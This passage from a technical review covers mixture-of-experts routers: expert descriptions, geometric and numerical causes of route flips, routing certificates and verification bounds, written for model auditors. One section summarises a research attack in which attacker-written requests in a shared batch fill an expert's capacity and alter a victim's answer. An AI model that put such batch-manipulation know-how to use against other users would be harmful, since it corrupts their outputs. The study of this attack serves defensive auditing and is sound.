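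Herbst and colleagues report F1 above 0.8 for most experts, but on an easier test. They used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, drawn from an expert's strongest activations. With equal numbers, always answering "selected" gives an F1 of 0.67.

### Routes follow the geometry of hidden states

Wang and colleagues start from the router's arithmetic. A linear map gives nearby inputs nearby outputs, so similar hidden states must receive similar logits:

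$$\|P h - P h'\| \le \|P\| \, \|h - h'\|$$

The number $\|P\|$ is the router's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change that it allows. Wang and colleagues refine this bound because hidden states vary mainly along some directions and very little along others. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that keeps the main directions and removes the rest. Splitting $h - h'$ into these two parts and applying the router to each gives

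$$\|P h - P h'\| \le \|P\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h - h')\| + \|P(I-\Pi)(h - h')\|.$$

If the second term is small, two tokens that agree along the main directions must have similar logits.

They checked this at the middle layer of five models, comparing every pair of tokens within 16 passages of web text. The plotted points form a triangle. Pairs with similar hidden states always had similar logits, but so did some pairs with different hidden states. Hidden-state similarity therefore isn't necessary for similar expert use, although they call it "necessary and sufficient" in their abstract. In the running example, (1.0, 0.8) and (5, −4) are far apart but share the route {1, 3}.

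Similar logits also don't guarantee the same route. The hidden states (0.91, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.91) have logits that differ by at most 0.04, but the router selects experts {1, 3} for one and {2, 3} for the other. Wang and colleagues removed the minor directions from hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048. The highest-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for over 40 per cent of tokens. Some of those changes may only reorder experts within the same route.

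The geometric account explains why experts can seem to specialize in subjects. Web text and mathematical text tend to produce different hidden states, so on average they use different experts. The account also explains why lists of tokens describe experts poorly in later layers. When Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context, gpt-oss-20b used largely the same experts in its first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers, as the surrounding words influenced the hidden state more.

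At a finer level, what a text is about predicts its experts less well. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems, written by 60 models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest group of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of the expert assignments. These groups overlapped by only about 60 per cent when two different models had solved the same problem, and by about the same amount when one model had solved two different problems. Which model wrote the solution therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved. All the texts were mathematics, so the result does not show whether some experts are selected for mathematics in general.

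Descriptions based on prompts may fail once the model starts generating text. In Ling-mini, pairs of related prompts used nearly identical experts. During generation, some pairs stayed similar and others diverged sharply, and it was not possible to predict from the prompts which pairs would diverge. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts until the model began its answer. Wang and colleagues did not find a comparable overlap in ERNIE-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, and suspect that it comes from the fixed way gpt-oss-20b begins its reasoning. RouterInterp's scores are based on existing text in the Pile, so they do not show how well its descriptions hold during generation.

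### Why routers and experts come to match

Training offers a reason for routes to reflect what experts compute. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, look at what happens when the router selects expert $i$ for a hidden state $h$. Let $u$ be the input weights of one neuron in that expert. The gradients of the task loss are

$$\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma\, h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nabla_{u}\mathcal{L} = \delta\, h,$$

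where $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are single numbers. Both gradients lie along $h$ because $w_i$ and $u$ each affect the result only through their product with $h$. Ahrac and colleagues assume that softmax covers only the selected experts, so the task loss does not change the rows of the others. Over many tokens, the expert's row in the router and its input weights become weighted sums of the same hidden states.

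They tested this on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Among selected experts, higher logits correlated with stronger responses from the expert's input neurons in all three models. The difference between selected and unselected experts was less consistent. Each expert has two input matrices, and in OLMoE both gave stronger responses for selected experts in every layer. In Qwen3 only one did on average, and in DeepSeek one of the two showed almost no difference. A shared history also does not guarantee that the two sets of weights align, because AdamW, a widely used optimiser, rescales each coordinate of an update separately.

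Ahrac and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a router that has no trained weights. It keeps a running average of the hidden states each expert has received and sends new tokens to the experts with the most similar averages, with a correction for load. In a billion-parameter model, this router raised training perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.6 per cent compared with a trained router. Much of what the trained router learned therefore seems to be which tokens resemble those an expert has already processed. This describes the mechanism usefully, but it does not give an expert a subject or a list of topics. Later designs use the same kind of similarity to make routers easier to interpret.

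The averages worked least well on rare words and on borderline tokens, where small changes flip the routing. The extra prediction error was 2.7 times as large on tokens with the narrowest gap between the last selected score and the next one as on those with the widest gap. A summary of typical tokens would probably have the same weakness.

Ahrac and colleagues trained two copies of a model that differed only in their load-balancing method. The average cosine similarity between router rows was about 0.6 with a balancing loss and about 0.2 without it. They conclude that the loss weakens the match between routers and experts. The similarity alone does not establish this, because the route depends on the differences $w_i - w_j$, and anything that all rows share cancels out of them.

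### From a good prediction to a rule

Rules based on these descriptions would often fail. On gpt-oss-20b, the version of RouterInterp with 64 active features had an average precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64. The rule "the router selects the expert whenever a passage matches the description" would therefore fail for 53 per cent of matching passages. The converse rule, "the router selects the expert only for passages that match", would fail for 36 per cent of the passages for which the router selects the expert. An auditor who relied on the converse rule and examined the expert only on matching inputs would miss these passages.

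The precision also depends on how often the router uses the expert. The averages mean that a description correctly picks out about 10 of the 15 positive test passages and wrongly picks out about 11 of the 85 negative ones. In a model that selects 4 of 128 experts, each expert receives about 3 per cent of tokens. If positive passages were equally rare and the error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 14 per cent. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, F1 would be about 0.72. A high score for an expert's description is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test examples were positive.

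Deciding whether a passage matches a description is also difficult. Lasy and colleagues had two people judge 150 passages against RouterInterp's descriptions, and the two agreed on about 81 per cent. Agreement between people and the scoring model was about 86 per cent, which supports using the model as a judge. But a specification has to settle every case by calculation, and the two people disagreed on almost one passage in five. A trained classifier could decide instead, but it would have the same drawbacks as the specification networks discussed earlier.

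Better descriptions would reduce the errors but might not produce a rule without exceptions. A description that was right for 99 per cent of tokens would be an excellent summary of an expert but would still be wrong about ten times in a document of 1,000 tokens. A single exception makes a rule false, and someone looking for one can choose inputs close to a routing boundary. RouterInterp even depends on passages in which a feature is active but the router does not select the expert, and these are counterexamples to any rule that the feature is enough for selection.

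A partial description can still help an auditor who only wants to know where to look, though. If an expert's description covers injuries and electronics, and the expert starts receiving many tokens from legal contracts, the change deserves attention. Single mismatches are too common to be useful, because at the average error rates above, a description disagrees with the router on about 16 of every 100 test passages even when nothing is wrong. A change in the mismatch rate is more informative. Over 400 independent passages, chance would typically move the rate by about two percentage points, so a rise from 16 to 25 per cent would be hard to dismiss as chance.

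The router's scores can serve the same purpose without any description. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens in 16 passages of web text, the average of the highest softmax weight fell. An auditor could therefore use unusually low weights to find unusual inputs. The auditor can then check the inequalities for that hidden state to see which experts were close to being swapped.

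## Fixing the conditions under which the router is checked

The inequalities so far treat the route as a function $S(h)$ of the hidden state alone. In a deployed model, the route can also depend on other users' requests to the server, the hardware and the software. If $c$ stands for these conditions, the deployed route is $S(h, c)$. The hidden state depends on $c$ too, because the earlier layers ran under the same conditions. A certificate for $S(h)$ therefore applies to the deployed model only if $c$ stays fixed or the proof covers every value $c$ can take.

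### Other requests in the batch

Servers process many requests together in a batch to make better use of the hardware. Plain top-k selection compares a token's logits only with one another, so the other requests do not enter into it directly. They do if each expert has a capacity limit, which is a maximum number of tokens it can process per batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula, which for $N$ tokens is

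$$\text{capacity} = \text{round}\left(\frac{k\,C\,N}{E}\right).$$

Setting $C$ to 1 leaves just enough room if the tokens spread evenly over the experts, and a larger $C$ leaves slack. In the scheme under study, the software goes through the batch in order, assigning each token to its first-choice expert, then makes a second pass for the second choices. Once an expert is full, it doesn't process later tokens assigned to it, and the layer leaves its contribution out of their sums. An expert can therefore satisfy every inequality for selection by a token and still not run on that token.

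Hayes and colleagues turned this into an attack on Mixtral. The model has no capacity limit by default, so they added one of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96. The victim's prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", came last in the batch, and the attacker wrote the seven other requests. At first the model gave "2" a probability of 26 per cent and "1" about 20 per cent. By the 60th step of a random search, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, so a token from the victim's prompt could no longer use it, and "1" became more likely than "2". The attack failed when the victim's prompt came first or when $C$ was 2 or more. Hayes and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy, and real attackers rarely control a whole batch. But the victim's text never changed, so a perturbation set made only of changed prompts would not have included this case.

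Some properties still hold under a capacity limit. Dropping a token only removes experts from its route, so for a given hidden state, a proof that the route stays inside a pool of experts is still valid, but a proof that the router always selects expert 3 is not. If the software instead sends the token to another expert with free space, the first proof fails too.

Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, notes that many production models are "dropless", meaning that their experts process every token routed to them. An auditor still has to ask whether the server limits expert capacity, because such limits can speed up inference. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes them and reports that dropping 12 per cent of overloaded tokens made an instruction-tuned Mixtral 85 per cent faster.

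Newer methods deliberately make a token's route depend on the batch. When a model generates text, fetching experts' weights from memory takes much of the time, and a batch can need many experts. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model selects 8 of 128 experts for each token and uses them evenly, 16 tokens will need about 82 different experts. Their method guarantees each token only its first $k_0$ choices. It then fills the remaining places with the token's next-best experts among those that the server must load for other tokens.

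Suppose the running example used this method with $k_0 = 1$. For the token with hidden state (1.0, 0.8), the router ranks the experts 1, 3, 2, 4. If this token is alone in the batch, only expert 1 runs. If it shares the batch with a token at (1, 1), whose top-ranked expert is 3, its route is {1, 3}. If the other token is instead at (0, 1), whose top-ranked expert is 2, the route is {1, 2}. Without knowing the batch, one can certify only that expert 1 runs.

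Benchmarks would probably not reveal this dependence on the batch. With $k_0 = 3$, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 80.0 on competition mathematics problems, against 80.4 with ordinary routing, although up to five of each token's eight experts depended on the batch. In that model the method cut the time spent in the mixture-of-experts layers by 39 per cent. *XShare* (2026) and *BASE* (2026) also select experts for the batch as a whole.

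Another family of designs, expert-choice routing, reverses the selection by keeping, for each expert, the tokens that score highest for it. Token $h$ then reaches expert $i$ ahead of token $h'$ if $w_i \cdot (h - h') > 0$, which depends on another token's hidden state. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that the selection uses whatever pool of tokens is visible at each pass. If a request is processed alone, the pool is its own text. The full form does not work in ordinary language models, which write from left to right, because a token may not depend on later ones.

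### Rounding and ties

Even when the routing rule doesn't depend on the batch, the batch can affect the arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01 after rounding. Kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on a chip, often add in the order that is fastest for the current batch size. Thinking Machines, an AI company, argued in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that varying load, and therefore varying batch size, is the main reason nearly all language model services can answer the same prompt differently.

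If rounding changes each logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the route cannot change as long as the routing margin is larger than $2\varepsilon$. In the worst case the lowest selected logit falls by $\varepsilon$ and the highest unselected one rises by $\varepsilon$. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, express the link between margin and precision as a scaling rule. With logits of a fixed scale and $p$-bit arithmetic, the hardware can resolve a margin $\eta$ when

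$$\eta = \Omega(2^{-p}),$$

that is, when $\eta$ is at least some constant times $2^{-p}$. Each extra bit halves the smallest margin that the arithmetic can resolve. The rule leaves the constant open, so it does not supply a value of $\varepsilon$ for a particular machine.

Between 1 and 2, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/128. At the hidden state (0.91, 0.909) of the running example, experts 1 and 2 have logits of 1.82 and 1.818, which both round to 1.8203125. Expert 3 has a higher logit and takes one of the two places, so the tie rule decides the other. A proof in exact arithmetic would correctly give the route {1, 3}, but software that breaks ties in favour of the higher-numbered expert would run {2, 3}. Computing the logits with more digits would remove this tie, but not the rounding errors that earlier layers put into the hidden state.

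Xin measured where such flips occur by repeatedly training small models from the same starting weights and data, changing only how the work was divided between processes. At the 16th training step, the routes that differed between two runs had a median margin 380 to 700 times smaller than those that agreed. Near-ties, where the margin was below one hundredth of the spread of the token's scores, made up 2.7 per cent of routes in models that selected 2 of 8 experts and 23.3 per cent in models that selected 16 of 64. The models had barely begun training, so these percentages may not carry over to a finished model.

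Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, isolated one source of rounding in a full-sized model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model adds up the outputs of six selected experts, which can be done in 720 orders. Zhu varied only this order at one layer and let the rest of the model run normally. Under one rounding scheme, the 720 orders led to ten different continuations of the prompt. In a second experiment, Zhu varied the order at every mixture-of-experts layer in 192 runs for each of four rounding schemes. Under three schemes, the routes changed in every run. Under the fourth, which matched the model's own arithmetic, every run kept the original routes. The order of addition therefore affected routing only with certain choices of precision. Zhu acknowledges that the experiment shows these route changes can happen but does not measure how often they occur on a real server.

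Kernels that always add in the same order remove the effect of batch size, but they are slower. According to *IsoMoE* (2026), switching on the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used serving program, reduced the throughput of Llama-3 models by up to 52 per cent. Fixing the order for every batch size also does not ensure that two kinds of hardware give the same results.

### The same model in two programs

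The best measurements of route changes come from reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers and its weights are adjusted according to their scores. Developers usually generate the answers with one program and compute the adjustments with another. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang. They then passed the same text through Megatron, a training program, with the same weights, and compared the routes.

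About 10 per cent of the routes differed between the training and serving programs, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different route in at least one layer. If the differences had been independent across the model's 48 layers, that second figure would have been above 99 per cent, so they were somewhat concentrated in particular tokens. A certificate computed in the training program would therefore have described the wrong route for about one in ten of the serving program's routing decisions, unless it allowed for the numerical differences between the two programs.

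Updating the weights also changes routes. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after one reinforcement-learning update of the base version of this model, roughly 10 per cent of the experts selected for the same answer were different. They give no further details of the measurement. Their figure counts experts, whereas the 10 per cent reported by Ma and colleagues counts routes. If each changed route in the experiment by Ma and colleagues swapped one of its eight experts, only about 1 per cent of selected experts changed. One update may therefore have altered the routing more than a complete change of software did.

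Retraining a model is an even bigger problem. When Xin changed only how the training work was divided, the resulting models predicted text equally well, but 92 per cent of their routes differed. A developer who repeats a training run with the same data and settings therefore cannot reuse the old certificate.

### What replaying recorded routes fixes

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to record which experts ran during generation and force the training program to use the same ones. Let $R$ be the recorded route and $g_i$ the training program's own logit for expert $i$. The weights become

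$$s_i = \frac{\exp(g_i)}{\sum_{j \in R} \exp(g_j)} \quad \text{for } i \in R.$$

Suppose the serving program computes the hidden state (0.91, 0.89) and the training program computes (0.89, 0.91), which exaggerates the numerical difference. These are the two nearby hidden states from the running example that have different routes. Replay restores the recorded route, {1, 3}, but expert 1's weight is 0.45 instead of the original 0.46.

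Replay therefore removes the difference in selection but leaves the smaller numerical differences. Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Replay reduced it from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they found for a smaller dense model. Training with GRPO, a standard algorithm, collapsed after 60 to 120 steps in three settings without replay, but did not collapse within 180 steps with it. Freezing the router's matrix did not prevent collapse. Routes can still change when the matrix is fixed, because the rest of the model continues to change the hidden states that the router receives.

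An auditor can use recorded routes to reconstruct which experts produced a particular answer. In Ma and colleagues' setup, the records are only 1/128 the size of the stored attention data. But they cover only text the model has already processed, so they don't guarantee how it will route the next prompt. The recorded route may also have depended on the batch.

Replay also becomes awkward when the weights change halfway through an answer. After the update, the serving program usually reprocesses the first half with the new weights and continues from there. The first half then has two sets of routes, one from its original generation and one from its reprocessing as context for the second half. Ma and colleagues show that one training pass cannot reproduce both sets. One of their solutions is to train on the two halves separately, which means processing the first half twice.

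Later work has kept replay. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it unchanged, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the error it introduces into training when the current router would no longer select the recorded route. Zheng and colleagues avoid the need for replay by scoring whole answers instead of single tokens, which makes training less sensitive to flips but does not prevent them.

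### What a routing certificate must declare

| Condition | What to declare | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file, including any load-balancing bias | One update or a repeated training run changes routes |
| Precision | The number formats of the weights, hidden states, logits and sums | Rounding can create a tie or reverse a narrow margin |
| Kernels | The software version, the hardware and the order of additions | The same weights gave different routes in SGLang and Megatron |
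| Batch rule | Any capacity limit, how the software counts it, and any sharing of experts between requests | Another user's text can change the route |
| Tie rule | Which expert wins when logits are equal | Exact inequalities leave ties undecided |

The developer can either hold each condition fixed in deployment or prove the property for a stated range of that condition. The second approach suits rounding if someone can establish a sound bound $\varepsilon$ that includes errors from earlier layers. It suits capacity limits less well, because a proof that an expert always runs would have to hold for the worst batch that other users could send.

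An operator can check for undeclared batch effects with the procedure in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), which runs each text alone twice, the second time as a control, and then in a batch. In a small dense model, the control changed none of 32,640 next-token predictions, and a batch of 32 changed 62, all where the leading logits were less than 0.05 apart. For a mixture-of-experts model, the operator should record the routes as well as the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that gpt-oss-20b gave three or four different completions of the same prompt in different batches, but could not attribute the differences to the router because it had no record of the selected experts. Matching text does not show that two runs match internally, because in Zhu's experiments the internal states could differ before the tokens did.

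## Computing how far an input is from a different route

Once an auditor has fixed the weights, the software and the batch rule, the route depends only on the hidden state. The auditor can then compute exactly how far the hidden state at the router's input has to move before the route changes, using a few hundred short calculations. Computing how far the prompt has to change is much harder, because a change to the prompt passes through every earlier layer before it reaches the router.

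### The exact distance at one router

A selected expert $i$ loses its lead over an unselected expert $j$ where their logits tie. With $g_i$ for the logit of expert $i$, the gap $g_i - g_j$ equals $(w_i - w_j)\cdot h$. This gap closes fastest when the hidden state moves directly against $w_i - w_j$, and it then shrinks by $\|w_i - w_j\|$ per unit of distance. Dividing the gap by this rate gives the distance to the tie. The smallest such distance over all pairs is the distance to the nearest flip:

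$$r(h) = \min_{i \in S,\; j \notin S} \frac{g_i - g_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

The running example has four pairs to check at $h = (1.0, 0.8)$, where the route is {1, 3}.

| Selected over unselected | Logit gap | Rate $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$ | Distance to the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.40 | 2.83 | 0.141 |
| 1 over 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.000 |
| 3 over 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.388 |
| 3 over 4 | 2.88 | 2.26 | 1.273 |

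The nearest route change is at (0.9, 0.9), where experts 1 and 2 tie. Every hidden state less than 0.141 away from $h$ has the route {1, 3}, and just beyond (0.9, 0.9) expert 2 replaces expert 1. The formula therefore gives both the nearest route change and the largest radius around $h$ that any method can certify for this router.

Redundant inequalities cannot make the minimum too small, because a tie that leaves the route unchanged is never closer than the nearest change of route. For example, the nearest tie between experts 3 and 2 is at about (0.68, 1.02), but expert 1 is no longer selected there, so the route is {2, 3} on both sides.

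For top-4 selection from 60 experts, each token needs 224 of these distances per layer. The rates depend only on the router's matrix, so the auditor can compute them once and reuse them for every token. The gaps include any load-balancing bias added to the logits, but the formula does not apply to a model that adds the bias after a sigmoid.

The formula measures movement after the normalisation step that precedes the router. When that step fixes the vector's length, some nearby points are unreachable, so the nearest reachable flip may be slightly further away than $r(h)$. The certificate remains sound because no reachable flip is closer than $r(h)$. In the running example, the nearest reachable flip would be at 0.1416 instead of 0.1414.

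The distance also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. If the set is a box, meaning each coordinate can move independently by up to the same amount, the formula divides by the sum of the absolute entries of $w_i - w_j$ instead of its length. The nearest flip then requires each coordinate to move by 0.40 / 4 = 0.1.

Properties weaker than exact stability, such as the route staying within a fixed pool of experts, can hold much further from the input. An unselected expert can enter the route only by overtaking at least one of the experts originally on it. For a given radius, a safe pool therefore consists of the original route and every unselected expert that ties with an originally selected one within that radius. In the running example, the closest such tie for expert 4 is 1.0 away, so the route stays within the pool {1, 2, 3} up to that distance. This routing-containment certificate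 needs no further calculation. It is sound but not exact, because expert 4 doesn't enter until 1.273, where it replaces expert 3.

### When the routing margin misleads

The routing margin at $h$, 0.28, is the gap between the logits of experts 3 and 2, but experts 1 and 2 flip first. The rows of experts 3 and 2 are similar, so moving the hidden state changes both logits in much the same way and their gap closes slowly. The rows of experts 1 and 2 are very different, so their gap closes almost four times as fast.

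The margin can also misrank tokens by how close they are to a different route. The hidden state (0.5, 0.2) has a margin of 0.22, smaller than that of $h$, so it looks more fragile. But its nearest flip is 0.212 away, 1.5 times as far as the nearest flip from $h$. Margins from different layers or models are even less comparable, because multiplying a router's matrix by ten would multiply all its gaps by ten without changing any distance or route.

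Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, use the margin to prove a lower bound on the distance. The route cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin. To convert this into a distance, they subtract the average row from every row of the router, then divide half the margin by the length of the longest resulting row. For the running example this gives 0.076, about half the true distance. The bound is sound but conservative because it assumes that the smallest gap closes at the fastest possible rate.

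The margin is the right measure when errors reach the logits independently, as rounding errors in the last multiplication can, or when the hidden state stays fixed and the router's weights change. If each row of the weights can move by up to $\delta$, each gap can shrink by up to $2\delta\|h\|$, so the pair with the smallest gap flips first. In the running example, that happens at $\delta = 0.109$.

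A developer who fine-tunes a router therefore needs to recompute the margins. *ReMoE* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained only the routers of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite so that consecutive tokens would reuse more of the same experts, and the overlap between consecutive routes rose by 26 to 27 per cent. The training penalised departures from the old router's softmax weights. This penalty discourages changes but sets no limit on them, and the developers wanted some routes to change.

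### Where the ties lie

Changing a hidden state along most directions has no effect on the route at that layer. After subtracting the average row of the router's weight matrix, Labzin and colleagues found that 63 independent directions determine the route in a version of OLMoE with 64 experts, although its hidden states have about two thousand dimensions. A change perpendicular to all 63 leaves every gap between expert scores at that router unchanged. It may still change the route at a later layer, because later routers respond to different directions.

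Within the directions that matter, ties between two experts take up far more room than ties between several. Tran Huu and colleagues classify the boundaries between routes by how many experts tie for the last place on the route. A tie between two experts imposes one equation on the hidden state and forms a flat surface. Ties between three experts generally impose two equations, so they occupy a set with one dimension fewer. When ties impose $n$ equations, the share of a large ball of radius $R$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ of them is at most a constant times

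$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{R}\right)^n.$$

In the running example, the boundaries between routes are the two diagonals. Experts tie in pairs along them, except at the origin, where all four logits are zero. In a disc of radius 10 around the origin, about 2.5 per cent of the area lies within 0.1 of a diagonal, and 0.01 per cent lies within 0.1 of the origin. Halving the 0.1 distance halves the first share and quarters the second.

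In a real model, ties between two experts dominate ties between three once $\varepsilon/R$ is small enough to outweigh two other factors. For hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the formula comparing three-way ties with two-way ties multiplies $\varepsilon/R$ by about 28. There are also more possible three-way ties, since 60 experts make 34,220 triples and only 1,770 pairs.

Tran Huu and colleagues then consider a hidden state that moves by Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. They prove that it almost surely leaves its region through a tie between two experts. A three-way tie would require two independent gaps to reach zero at the same instant, which has probability zero. The walk can still spend time near a three-way tie, but their bound on the expected time there shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^n$.

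They also give a lower bound on the probability that the walk has left its region by a given time. If $s$ is the standard deviation that the noise has reached in each coordinate by then, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{flip}) \ge 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(h)}{s}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$. With $r(h) = 0.141$ and $s = 0.1$, the route flips at some point along the walk with a probability of at least 15.7 per cent. If the walk continues until $s$ is 0.2, the figure rises to 48 per cent.

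The factor of two arises because the walk can cross the tie and come back. By symmetry, half the walks that reach the tie end on the original side. An auditor who adds the noise in a single step and looks only at the result should therefore see a flip in about 7.9 per cent of trials. The two figures describe the same router and the same amount of noise, so anyone reporting a flip rate needs to state which procedure produced it.

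This bound can show that a route is fragile but can't certify one, because it is only a lower bound on the flip probability. It also assumes that the direction of the change is random. In 2,048 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate has a typical length of about 4.5. If one tie is 0.141 away and the rest are remote, this noise leaves the route unchanged along most walks. An attacker who moves straight towards the tie, however, can flip the route with a change only slightly longer than 0.141. Tran Huu and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial changes may behave differently from random drift.

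They illustrate the jump at a tie with a four-layer image classifier that selects 4 of 32 experts. They took an input with an especially large jump, found the nearest boundary by the same kind of projection, and moved the input across it. The difference in output did not shrink towards zero as the steps became smaller. (They go on to smooth the router near ties, which removes the jump.)

Volume is only a rough guide to how often near-ties occur, because text produces some hidden states far more often than others. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Rastegar, 2026) instead uses boundary mass, the probability that the two highest logits are within a width $w$ of each other. For top-1 selection with sufficiently regular routers and inputs, boundary mass is proportional to $w$ when $w$ is small, with a constant that depends on how densely the inputs fall along the boundary.

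Suppose a top-1 router chooses between experts 1 and 2 of the running example, and each coordinate of the hidden state independently follows a standard normal distribution. The gap between the logits then has a standard deviation of 2.83. It is smaller than 0.1 for about 2.8 per cent of inputs and smaller than 0.01 for about 0.28 per cent. If the inputs clustered along the diagonal, gaps this small would be more common, even though the router and its boundary would be the same.

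Rastegar distinguishes boundary mass from the probability that any two logits are close. That probability is larger because it includes near-ties between experts that are both far from being selected. With top-k selection, the relevant near-ties are between the experts ranked $k$ and $k+1$.

He checks his predictions only on synthetic data, so the theory gives the relationship but not the share of near-ties in a trained language model. Xin's measurements do not provide that share either, because they come from barely trained models and use a different definition of a near-tie. An auditor with access to the weights can measure the share directly by computing $r(h)$ for every token in a sample of text. The result applies to that sample, and tokens in another kind of text may lie closer to the boundaries.

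### Carrying the check back to the prompt

If the perturbation set is a short list of prompts, the auditor can run the model on all of them and compare the routes, which proves the property for that list under the same computing conditions. A prompt with ten replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 40 variants if only one word may change, and 9,765,624 if any number may change.

When a set of changed inputs is too large to enumerate, a verifier computes bounds. It starts with a simple shape that contains every changed input, such as a box around the vectors that represent a word and its synonyms. For each layer, it computes a shape that is certain to contain every possible output, then uses that shape as the input to the next layer. At the router, it checks the routing inequalities over the whole shape. The method is sound because the shapes contain every possible output, but they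 usually also contain extra points, including vectors that no word produces.

Albarghouthi covers three families of shape. Intervals record only the lowest and highest value of each number. Zonotopes and polyhedra also record linear relations between the numbers, such as two numbers always rising together. They take more computation but include fewer impossible combinations of values.

At the router, it again helps to subtract one logit from another before looking for the worst case. Suppose the bounds from the earlier layers place each coordinate of the hidden state within 0.09 of (1.0, 0.8). Bounding each logit separately puts expert 3 between 1.682 and 2.078 and expert 2 between 1.42 and 1.78. The ranges overlap, so this method gives no certificate. Bounding the differences instead gives

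$$g_3 - g_2 \ge 0.28 - 0.09 \times (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.19,$$
$$g_1 - g_2 \ge 0.40 - 0.09 \times (2 + 2) = 0.04.$$

The other two gaps stay above 2.5, so the route is {1, 3} throughout the box. Separate bounds can certify this router only up to about 0.067 per coordinate, while bounding the differences certifies it up to the true limit of 0.1.

A small earlier layer shows how the bounds widen before they reach the router. Let this layer read one number $p$, which is 0 for the original prompt and can vary between $-u$ and $u$. Two neurons use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

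$$A = \max(0,\, p), \qquad B = \max(0,\, 0.8p).$$

The hidden state is $(1.0 + A,\; 0.8 + B)$. The route stays {1, 3} as long as $x - y = 0.2 + A - B$ is positive, since the other inequalities continue to hold here. $B$ never exceeds $A$, so the route never changes, however large $u$ is.

With intervals, $A$ can be as low as 0 and $B$ as high as $0.8u$. These two extremes cannot occur together, but intervals bound $A$ and $B$ separately, so they guarantee only that $x - y$ is at least $0.2 - 0.8u$.

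Linear bounds do better. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, describe the usual way to bound a ReLU, which encloses its bent graph in a triangle. For $B$, the three sides are

$$B \ge 0, \qquad B \ge 0.8p, \qquad B \le 0.4(p + u).$$

The triangle keeps the connection between $B$ and $p$, but at $p = 0$ it still allows $B$ to reach $0.4u$, although the neuron's real output is 0. The worst value of $x - y$ becomes $0.2 - 0.4u$.

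The verifier can remove this slack by splitting the problem at $p = 0$ into two exact cases. When $p$ is negative, both neurons output 0 and $x - y$ is 0.2. When $p$ is positive, $x - y$ is $0.2 + 0.2p$.

| Method | Values of $u$ it can certify |
|---|---|
| Intervals | Below 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | Below 0.5 |
| Splitting at $p = 0$ | All |

Splitting can double the number of cases for each neuron whose input can be positive or negative, so 30 such neurons can produce about a billion cases. Antal and colleagues note that the number of sets in their exact method grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Their approximate method keeps a single set and scales better. Many current experts use smooth activation functions, which have no bend to split at, so a verifier has to divide the range of inputs instead.

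Branch and bound combines the two approaches. The verifier first tries bounds that are quick to compute on the whole perturbation set. If they don't prove the property, it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the set in two and tries again on each half. It discards every part that the bounds certify and continues with the rest. In the example with $u = 0.6$, linear bounds fail on the whole range but succeed on both halves. The method works well when a few splits are enough to certify most of the set. Otherwise the number of uncertified parts keeps growing, and the verifier runs out of time without an answer.

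A fitted model of the earlier layers cannot replace these bounds. Labzin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the routing-relevant part of the hidden state at one router from the same part at the previous router. Across four models, the map explained between 39 and 71 per cent of the variation. A certificate requires a limit on the error for every input in the perturbation set, which a good average fit does not provide.

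### When an earlier layer may flip

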